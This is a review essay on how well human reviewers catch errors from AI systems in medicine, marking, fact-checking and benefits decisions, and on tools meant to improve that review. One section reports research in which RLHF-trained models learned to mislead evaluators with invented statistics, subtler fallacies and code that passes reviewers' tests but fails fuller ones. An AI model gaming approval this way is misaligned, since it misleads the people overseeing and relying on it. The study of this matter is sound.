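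Later work on clinicians has mostly supported the average result. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that the pair seldom beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, which reproduces the abstract, adds that junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. It also reports that clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first, which fits the heart-sound result. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports an exception, in which students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either students or the model alone.

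*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the pessimistic reading. It re-analyses all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and argues that the experiments were designed with too little regard for how people learn. A radiologist who reviews 50 images with an unfamiliar system has little opportunity to discover where it fails. If that explains the losses, they should shrink as reviewers get to know the system, provided someone tells them which outputs were wrong.

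### Wrong advice from language models

The mammography suggestions were categories without explanations. A language model can also give reasons, and a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis might be harder for reviewers to reject than a wrong category alone.

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the model's advice unmodified. For the other group, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

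Physicians who received unmodified advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those exposed to the errors scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' leading diagnoses were right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1 per cent with the errors. All the physicians had been trained in critical evaluation, but the errors still affected their performance. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group.

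These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong answer. Half of the exposed group's cases came with unaltered advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the planted errors affected only the three altered cases, the exposed group scored about 28 points lower on those. However, the study had no group that worked without AI. A physician who ignored a wrong answer and diagnosed the case alone could still score below a colleague who received correct advice, so part of the gap may come from lacking that advice rather than from being misled.

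A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, repeated the set-up with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had similar training, so the gain suggests that some errors got through because physicians had no warning of where to look. Every participant received the errors, so the trial measures how much the warnings helped but not how much harm the errors did.

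Physicians who doubt a model's answer do not always improve their own. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed real cases of rare blood disease, then saw a language model's answer and later its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, the physicians tended to rate it as neutral or poor, yet their own answers often stayed the same or got worse. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for its odds ratio runs from about 6 to nearly 5,900.

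### The same mistake with a different label

Medical trials rarely separate deference to AI from deference to advice in general. A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion from an AI might also have followed it from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were right, so anyone could work out the fair mark. In one version, the student had four right answers and deserved 8, so 5 was too harsh. In the other, the student had one right answer and deserved 2, so 5 was too lenient. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark, and told the rest that an AI grader had.

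When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Their final marks were on average 1.59 points away from the fair mark under the AI label, compared with 1.39 points under the human label. After controlling for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the 1.39-point gap. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

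Teachers were poor at correcting the mark whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a colleague. The proposed 5 was 3 points from the fair mark, and even when the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, teachers removed only about half of that error. Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general reluctance to move far from a number that someone has already proposed. The AI label increased that reluctance, but only for one kind of error.

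The label's effect on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between groups were uncertain, but the results do not support the idea that familiarity with technology makes someone a better reviewer.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the AI grader's perceived competence, but this explanation is less secure than the result. They asked about competence only after teachers had entered their marks. They also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's, even when the mark was harsh, and it is hard to see why teachers would defer more to a grader they considered less able. Perhaps strictness looks more like rigour in an AI than in a colleague. The smaller difference in ability ratings for harsh marks might suggest this, but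 the experiment did not test it directly.

It is unknown whether this pattern extends beyond marking. If it held in a benefits office, reviewers would be less likely to correct a wrongful refusal by an AI than one by a colleague, but no less likely to correct a wrongful payment.

### When experts resisted the error

Experts sometimes catch most of an AI's mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using errors that the model made by itself. In their experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw a language model's answers with the sources it cited and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

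In 48 decisions, the physicians were right and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6 per cent). They were much more likely to keep it when they judged that none of the cited sources supported the model's answer (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought at least one did (8 of 23).

Citations give reviewers evidence they can check, and they largely worked as intended. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer were far more likely to adopt a correct one from the model when they thought the sources backed it (76.9 per cent against 34 per cent). The problem arises when a source appears to support a wrong answer. But Chanda and colleagues relied on the physicians' own judgement of whether the sources supported an answer, rather than assigning support at random, and physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more favourably. The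 study therefore can't establish that the citations caused the lapses, and the crucial comparison rests on only 48 decisions.

Physicians also scored lower than the model alone. On the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations, the published percentages imply that the model got 168 right, or 87.5 per cent. The physicians' 82.6 per cent covers a larger set of questions, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they resemble the pattern in the meta-analysis, where AI helped people but the pair did not outperform the AI.

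The lowest rate of harm was in a pathology experiment. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a crossover trial in which pathologists reviewed lung samples with and without AI assistance. The AI displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of those 120 (10%) met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists didn't necessarily catch the AI's error in the other 108, since these may include samples they would have misread without AI.

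Cardiologists also did well, by their own account. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented or unsupported details) in 6.5 per cent of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that cardiologists who oversaw the model identified its hallucinations in most cases, and that the combination made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists often called the mistakes mild. In one example, the model stated a finding that the heart scan report did not explicitly contain, a mistake that a reader could find by comparing the two. The 6.5 per cent includes only the hallucinations that the cardiologists reported, so we can't tell from it how many they missed.

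Experts can also err by trusting an AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard, on a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78 per cent of them by one common measure of accuracy, yet its assistance produced no improvement on average because they gave its output too little weight. Reviewers like these would reject many correct outputs as well as many wrong ones, which counts heavily against them in the break-even formula when the AI is accurate. The assistance helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposed showing the AI's opinion only to clinicians who are uncertain, and letting the AI handle the cases it is confident about.

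### From the laboratory to daily work

Researchers in a laboratory know which outputs are wrong. They can also assign people at random to receive good or bad advice, so a difference between the groups is evidence that the advice caused it.

Researchers, however, have to plant many errors to get enough of them in a short session. In the mammogram experiment, 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial the advice was wrong in half of the cases. Few organisations would keep a system that failed so often. Frequent errors ought to make people suspicious, so reviewers would probably catch a smaller share where errors are rare. Bainbridge's argument about wandering attention would also predict this. The lung pathology trial suggests otherwise, since predictions were wrong in only 2.3 per cent of observations and did little harm. These results cannot settle how rarity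 affects detection, because the tasks, the experts and the measures of harm all differ.

Other differences from real work could also make laboratory reviewers look either worse or better than they are. A physician at work can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and a mistake could hurt somebody. The Greek teachers marked a single exercise for a fictional student, in return for a €0.50 donation to charity. But they also had a list of the right answers and no queue of other work, which could make them look better. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue in real marking could increase reliance on the AI or prompt stronger independent judgment.

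Short sessions also can't show whether reviewers learn a system's weaknesses over months or lose the habit of looking for them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most measured short-term performance on a task instead of outcomes for patients or the health system. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual measures, such as trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task, often don't show when an AI is useful to clinicians. For example, a doctor may need help deciding what to do for a patient more than she needs a second opinion on one image.

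For these reasons, a detection rate from an experiment cannot simply be used in the break-even formula for another workplace. A hospital that wanted to know whether its physicians improve on its AI would need its own figures, which it could get, for instance, by planting known errors among ordinary cases, with safeguards for patients.

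## Experiments with reviewers who lack the expertise to judge the output

The doctors in these experiments could form their own view of a case and compare it with the AI's, but many reviewers can't. A benefits officer who has never learned the rules on resigning for medical reasons has no answer of her own to compare with the draft. She has to judge it by features such as how well it reads, how long it is, how sure it sounds and whether it looks like a proper ruling.

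### When polish stops being a sign of knowledge

Reviewers can reasonably judge a colleague's draft by its clear reasoning and exact citations, because these usually take some knowledge to produce. A language model generates text by predicting each word from the ones before it, and its prose can be just as polished when the content is wrong.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, warn against mistaking verbal fluency for diagnostic accuracy. They describe a test in which Hong and colleagues gave the same brain scan to five leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. One model mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for a bleed, which needs very different treatment, and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. When the models graded each other's reports, one read the scan as recent damage pressing on the surrounding tissue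 and another as old damage with shrinkage. A radiologist could settle the matter by looking at the scan. A reviewer who can't read scans would have two professional-sounding reports and no good way to choose between them. (This was a single scan, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.)

Length and confidence can mislead reviewers in the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are long or assertive. It also cites a model that learned from users' votes on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to write longer, lower-quality answers.

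Their own experiment includes an example of misleading format. A model had to answer a question about open-access publishing from a passage, and it supported the wrong answer with invented statistics in what looked like quotations. The person checking the answer agreed with it and gave the "statement and statistics" as the reason.

A reviewer in this position also has trouble finding out how often she is wrong. Recognising a mistake takes much the same knowledge as avoiding it, and in most jobs nobody tells her later which approved outputs were bad. She could go on trusting well-written outputs for years without learning that some were wrong.

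### Training a model on people's approval

Developers may unintentionally make this problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters reward answers that merely look right, the model can improve its score by producing more convincing answers, even if they are no more accurate.

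Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with nobody trying to make the model deceptive. For two tasks, they had people judge outputs from models before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained one version of the model on ratings of similar arguments and another on general ratings by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

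In the programming task, the model wrote a short program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases.

After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the outputs, by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in the two versions of the reading task and by 14.3 points in programming, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The table shows how the evaluators' judgments changed. Its detection rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, to keep the comparison fair.

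| Task | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | Error rate after | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot ratings | 40.8% | 48.2% | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 70.4% | 52.1% |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. Someone guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time, so the arguments must have led people away from the truth.

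The evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest how RLHF made errors harder to detect. Before RLHF, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot. Its argument might start by supporting answer A and end by supporting answer B, or cite invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, its invented evidence was more convincing and its fallacies were subtler. Programs written after RLHF contained fewer of the careless mistakes that experienced programmers look for first, and they were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Wrong programs then passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator had written. In one case, the program that fooled the evaluator passed only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent but failed the evaluator's first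 test.

Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task with both models. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the later model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the decline wasn't due to less effort. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after RLHF, which means the result didn't come from a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues also trained models to be correct instead of to win approval. Those models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the approval signal caused the decline.

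Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. They chose this reward because people in a pilot usually wrote only two or three simple tests. It agreed with human judgments almost as well as two people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and the reading models, which learned from real human ratings, misled people even more. Both findings weaken the objection that the choice of reward built the weakness into the programming model.

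None of the evaluators was a novice, but they lacked time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or a little under 4,000 words, which hardly anyone can read carefully in three minutes. These capable readers were therefore in much the same position as the officer who doesn't know the law, because they had the model's argument and little to test it against. The experiment can't show whether true novices would do worse, or whether the same evaluators would have resisted the argument if they'd had an hour.

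It also used models that were small even in 2024. Developers now train much larger models, partly on signals such as whether code runs or a mathematical answer is right, so these percentages don't show how often current systems mislead people. The mechanism could still matter to a deployer. If a benefits agency tuned its drafting tool to raise the share of drafts that officers sign, it would be training the tool on approval, and it could mistake a rising share for progress even if the drafts had not improved.

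### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

The largest test of people without expertise concerns medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms described in a short scenario. Participants had to decide what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

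The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
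| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find where the models' knowledge was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model. When they failed to mention one, it was often because people had left out important symptoms. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely. This part of the loss matters little for the benefits officer, because her system reads the file without her help.

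The rest of the loss came when participants chose among the model's suggestions, which is much closer to what a reviewer does. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have been right 34 per cent of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad, by less than five percentage points.

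Some participants cited the signals described earlier when explaining their choices. One said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back some information and used it to test the model's suggestions, which was sensible and required no medical training. In the most worrying pair of conversations, two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each saw only one answer, so neither could know that the advice was inconsistent.

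The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favors longer answers, and participants wrote short ones. But the comparison with the control group doesn't depend on how the models performed alone, and it shows no benefit from using the models.

Bean and colleagues collected these answers between August and October 2024. Newer models would probably do better alone, but the researchers consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better. Tests with simulated users are a poor substitute for tests with real ones. When the researchers replaced the participants with patients simulated by another language model, 60.7 per cent of the simulated patients named a relevant condition, but they did well on different scenarios from the real participants. A deployer that tested its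 review step with simulated reviewers could likewise overestimate how well real reviewers would do.

### The same explanations, read by laypeople and doctors

Bean and colleagues had no doctors use the models, so their study can't show how much expertise would have helped. Orson Xu and colleagues studied people with a wider range of expertise in an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, which Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes. Almost 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language.

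These explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. These were the largest effects in the study. Physicians' accuracy stayed about the same, even when the AI gave a convincing case for a wrong diagnosis.

Medical students, who know some medicine but have seen few patients, deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the experienced doctors did. In the mammogram experiment, too, more experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better. Xu's account is that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, whereas for a less experienced person it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

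Explanations could make laypeople more accurate overall while making them worse at catching the AI's errors. Suppose that the two figures, a gain of 13 when the AI is right and a loss of 21 when it is wrong, are percentage points measured from the same baseline. The explanations then help laypeople on average whenever the AI is right in more than about 62 per cent of cases, because 13 × 0.62 is about equal to 21 × 0.38. With an AI that is right nine times in ten, laypeople gain nearly 10 points overall, entirely because they agree more often with a good system. An agency that measured only the accuracy of final decisions would conclude that the explanations had made its reviewers better, and would miss that they caught fewer errors.

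The physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion, and most when the suggestion came with an explanation. The heart-sound experiment pointed the other way. The dermatology study probably deserves more weight because it was much larger, although many of its participants were not doctors.

### Wrong answers that anyone could check

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people miss errors even in tasks they understand. They used puzzles that need no special knowledge, but each has a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known example of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Checking a proposed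 answer takes a few seconds of arithmetic.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people each answered seven such puzzles. About a third worked without AI. The rest could consult a chatbot that researchers had instructed to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, always with a short explanation. People without AI got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent right when it was wrong.

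Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and participants without AI got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many who agreed with the chatbot would presumably have made the same mistake alone. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm, because the researchers assigned access at random. This 14-point fall includes puzzles on which people ignored the chat. If merely having the chat available did not affect accuracy on those puzzles, its wrong answers lowered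 accuracy by about 27 points when people did consult it.

These people overrode 20.2 per cent of the wrong answers and 7.3 per cent of the right ones. By the break-even formula from the theory section, reviewers with those rates would reduce errors only if more than about 27 per cent of the AI's answers were wrong, an error rate few organisations would accept. This assumes that every override of a wrong answer led to the right one, and the threshold would be higher if some did not.

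The participants also had little sense of how well they were doing. Those with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77.0 per cent, against 65.3 per cent without it), although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the AI had been wrong as when it had been right. Still, people who felt surer of an answer were somewhat more likely to be right.

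Money and feedback helped in the third experiment, in which some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right.

| Third experiment | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Share of AI answers that must be wrong for review to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 38% |
| Bonus and immediate feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 16% |

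The improvement is unusual because people overrode more wrong answers and fewer right ones. In signal detection terms, they got better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The bonus and feedback also made people better at the puzzles in general, but the harm from bad advice did not shrink. Participants who received the bonus and feedback got 64.2 per cent right on a puzzle without AI and 45.5 per cent right when the AI was wrong, a larger drop than in the other group. That comparison is rough, since each person answered only one puzzle without AI.

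The design can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. This matters for a benefits agency, which can pay officers for accuracy but usually can't tell them within seconds whether a decision was right. An officer may find out only months later, if the claimant appeals.

In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. They got fewer right, but they followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time did (72.3 and 74.6 per cent). Giving reviewers more time may therefore help little if they don't use it to check the AI's output.

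People differed a good deal in how likely they were to follow the AI's wrong answers. In the first experiment, those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow them, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. In the second experiment, trust again predicted following, but the intelligence score did not. An agency that chose reviewers for their intelligence would therefore not necessarily get people who question the AI's answers.

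The short sessions also don't show how habit affects reviewers. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary on public-sector AI that draws on his own experiments, Spatola (2026) writes that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them deliberate. When a system that gave direct answers later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The commentary gives no figures, so the size of this effect is unclear. If it is large, a reviewer who understands the subject could still miss a mistake that she would have caught before she came to rely on the system.

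### Visible errors and hidden ones

Expertise doesn't fully determine who catches errors. Wen and colleagues' programmers knew Python but missed almost half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF. Shaw and Nave's participants needed only arithmetic to check the answers, and they also missed errors. Untrained people in the face-matching study described earlier, however, caught a significant number of the algorithms' false matches, because most people can compare two faces.

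A better predictor may be whether the output contains a cue that the reviewer can interpret. In one conversation, a medical chatbot advised a participant in the UK to call a partial American phone number and then to ring "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency line. People can recognise that mistake without medical training. Bean and colleagues also saw participants steer a conversation away from a model's mistakes, and they conclude that people without expertise can manage some errors effectively. The person whom the model told to lie down in a dark room had no such cue. That advice is reasonable for a migraine, and recognising the danger in this case required knowing what a bleed around the brain feels like.

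The same holds for the benefits officer, who has no legal training. She could notice that a draft gives the wrong name, contradicts itself or refers to a document that isn't in the file, but however carefully she read it, she could not tell that it applies an outdated test for good cause.

Training on approval also tends to remove visible errors first, because raters mark them down. In the programming task, people caught 70 per cent of the wrong programs produced before RLHF, many of which failed the first test anyone tried. A novice who successfully checked an early version of a system could therefore catch far fewer errors after an upgrade, even if the new version made just as many.

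Explanations help only if they make hidden errors visible. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that found explanations reduce over-reliance when using them is easier than doing the task unaided and when people have a real incentive to look closely. A page reference meets the first condition, but a fluent paragraph about "good cause" doesn't help an officer without legal training, who can't judge whether it is right.

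## Experiments on tools and procedures meant to improve review

If an agency's officers miss errors, it can change what they see, when they see it, which drafts they review and what other checks the work gets. Researchers have tested such changes on doctors and on people recruited online. A useful aid helps reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones, rather than making them accept more or fewer of both.

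### Explanations

When a draft includes reasons, the officer can in principle check them and reject the draft if they are unsound. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely evaluate each explanation because doing so takes effort. They instead form a general impression of the system's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve. Since wrong drafts also include reasons, people may become more willing to accept wrong drafts as well as correct ones.

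In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of AI predictions with 457 clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. MDedge reports that 226 of them saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard AI model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out that explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased model, even though they showed that it was relying on irrelevant features such as low bone density. The clinicians either overlooked this or didn't treat it as a reason to distrust the prediction.

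Language models can give explanations in words, which might be easier to evaluate. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

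Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors, but their figures give this little support. Radiologists accepted 30.4 per cent of the wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and between 25.0 and 30.6 per cent of those without it. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its diagnoses more accurate (80 per cent, against 75 per cent), so this group had better advice. The group kept its advantage after a statistical adjustment for the better advice, but the reasoning had no significant effect in cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

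The list of five diagnoses seems to have made errors harder to reject. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave it as their answer 63 to 80 per cent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so physicians stop considering others. The comparison between formats is rough because GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats.

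Experiments outside medicine have mostly found that explanations increase people's agreement with AI without improving their judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed 74.6 per cent of correct advice with explanations and 69.9 per cent without them, but how often they overrode wrong advice did not change significantly (37.7 and 40.0 per cent). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people who saw only a prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not make decisions more accurate.

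*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a clear benefit, using questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The published figures imply that the AI answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly.

| What participants saw | Agreed with correct AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
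| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the language model's explanations, participants accepted more right answers, corrected more wrong ones, and outperformed the AI. This is probably because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text without knowing any law. Participants still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

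### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the officer decides a claim before she opens the draft, the draft can't influence her first judgment, and she can look again wherever the two differ. Designs that make people think before they accept an answer are called cognitive forcing.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One design required an answer before showing the AI's suggestion, another showed the suggestion only on request, and the third imposed a 30-second wait. Together, the three designs reduced but did not eliminate reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. This combined result supports designs that force people to think, but it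 doesn't show that answering first in particular helps.

The most effective designs were also the least popular, so an agency that chose software based on its officers' preferences might pick a less effective design. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the least encouragement to check.

Later evidence on judging first is mixed. Physicians in the dermatology study described earlier deferred less to the AI when they formed an opinion first, but judging first brought no improvement in the heart-sound experiment. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if they arrived before physicians had formed a hypothesis and did little if they arrived afterwards. These findings may be compatible, because a person who has committed to an answer may resist both wrong and right advice. Judging first would then help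 most when the AI is often wrong.

How well a reviewer can catch errors by deciding each case herself also depends on her subject expertise. Suppose an officer checks 1,000 AI drafts on whether to pay a claim, 50 of which reach the wrong decision, and her own mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If she decides 90 per cent of claims correctly, she will disagree with 140 drafts, including 45 of the 50 wrong ones. An officer without legal training who gets 60 per cent right will disagree with 410 drafts, including only 30 of the wrong ones. She then has to work out which of the 410 to overturn, which takes the knowledge she lacks. Both officers also have to decide every claim from scratch, so the AI saves them little time.

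Withholding part of the explanation is a less demanding alternative. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants, on finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar. People who saw only a partial explanation relied less on incorrect suggestions. But most people could do both tasks themselves, so the experiments don't show that the method works when reviewers lack expertise in the subject.

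### Confidence scores and routing

An AI system can often estimate how likely it is to be right. An agency can show that estimate to the reviewer or use it to decide which drafts she sees.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) cites studies in which information about a model's uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice. The LSAT results suggest that this benefit is limited. Seeing probabilities made participants more sceptical but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They corrected more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

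In routing, the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. A second AI searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. When confidence was 62 per cent or less, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority vote of several people recruited online, whom they had not selected for fact-checking skill.

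Overall, the AI was more accurate than the people, but on the 280 low-confidence sentences it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the people's majority vote. Routing those sentences to people therefore raised accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent. When the people could also see evidence that the AI had gathered, accuracy reached 91.3 per cent.

| Arrangement | Errors in the 280 doubtful sentences | Errors in the other 1,638 |
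|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 111 | 125 |
| People decide the doubtful ones without help | 80 | 125 |
| People decide the doubtful ones with evidence | 43 | 125 |

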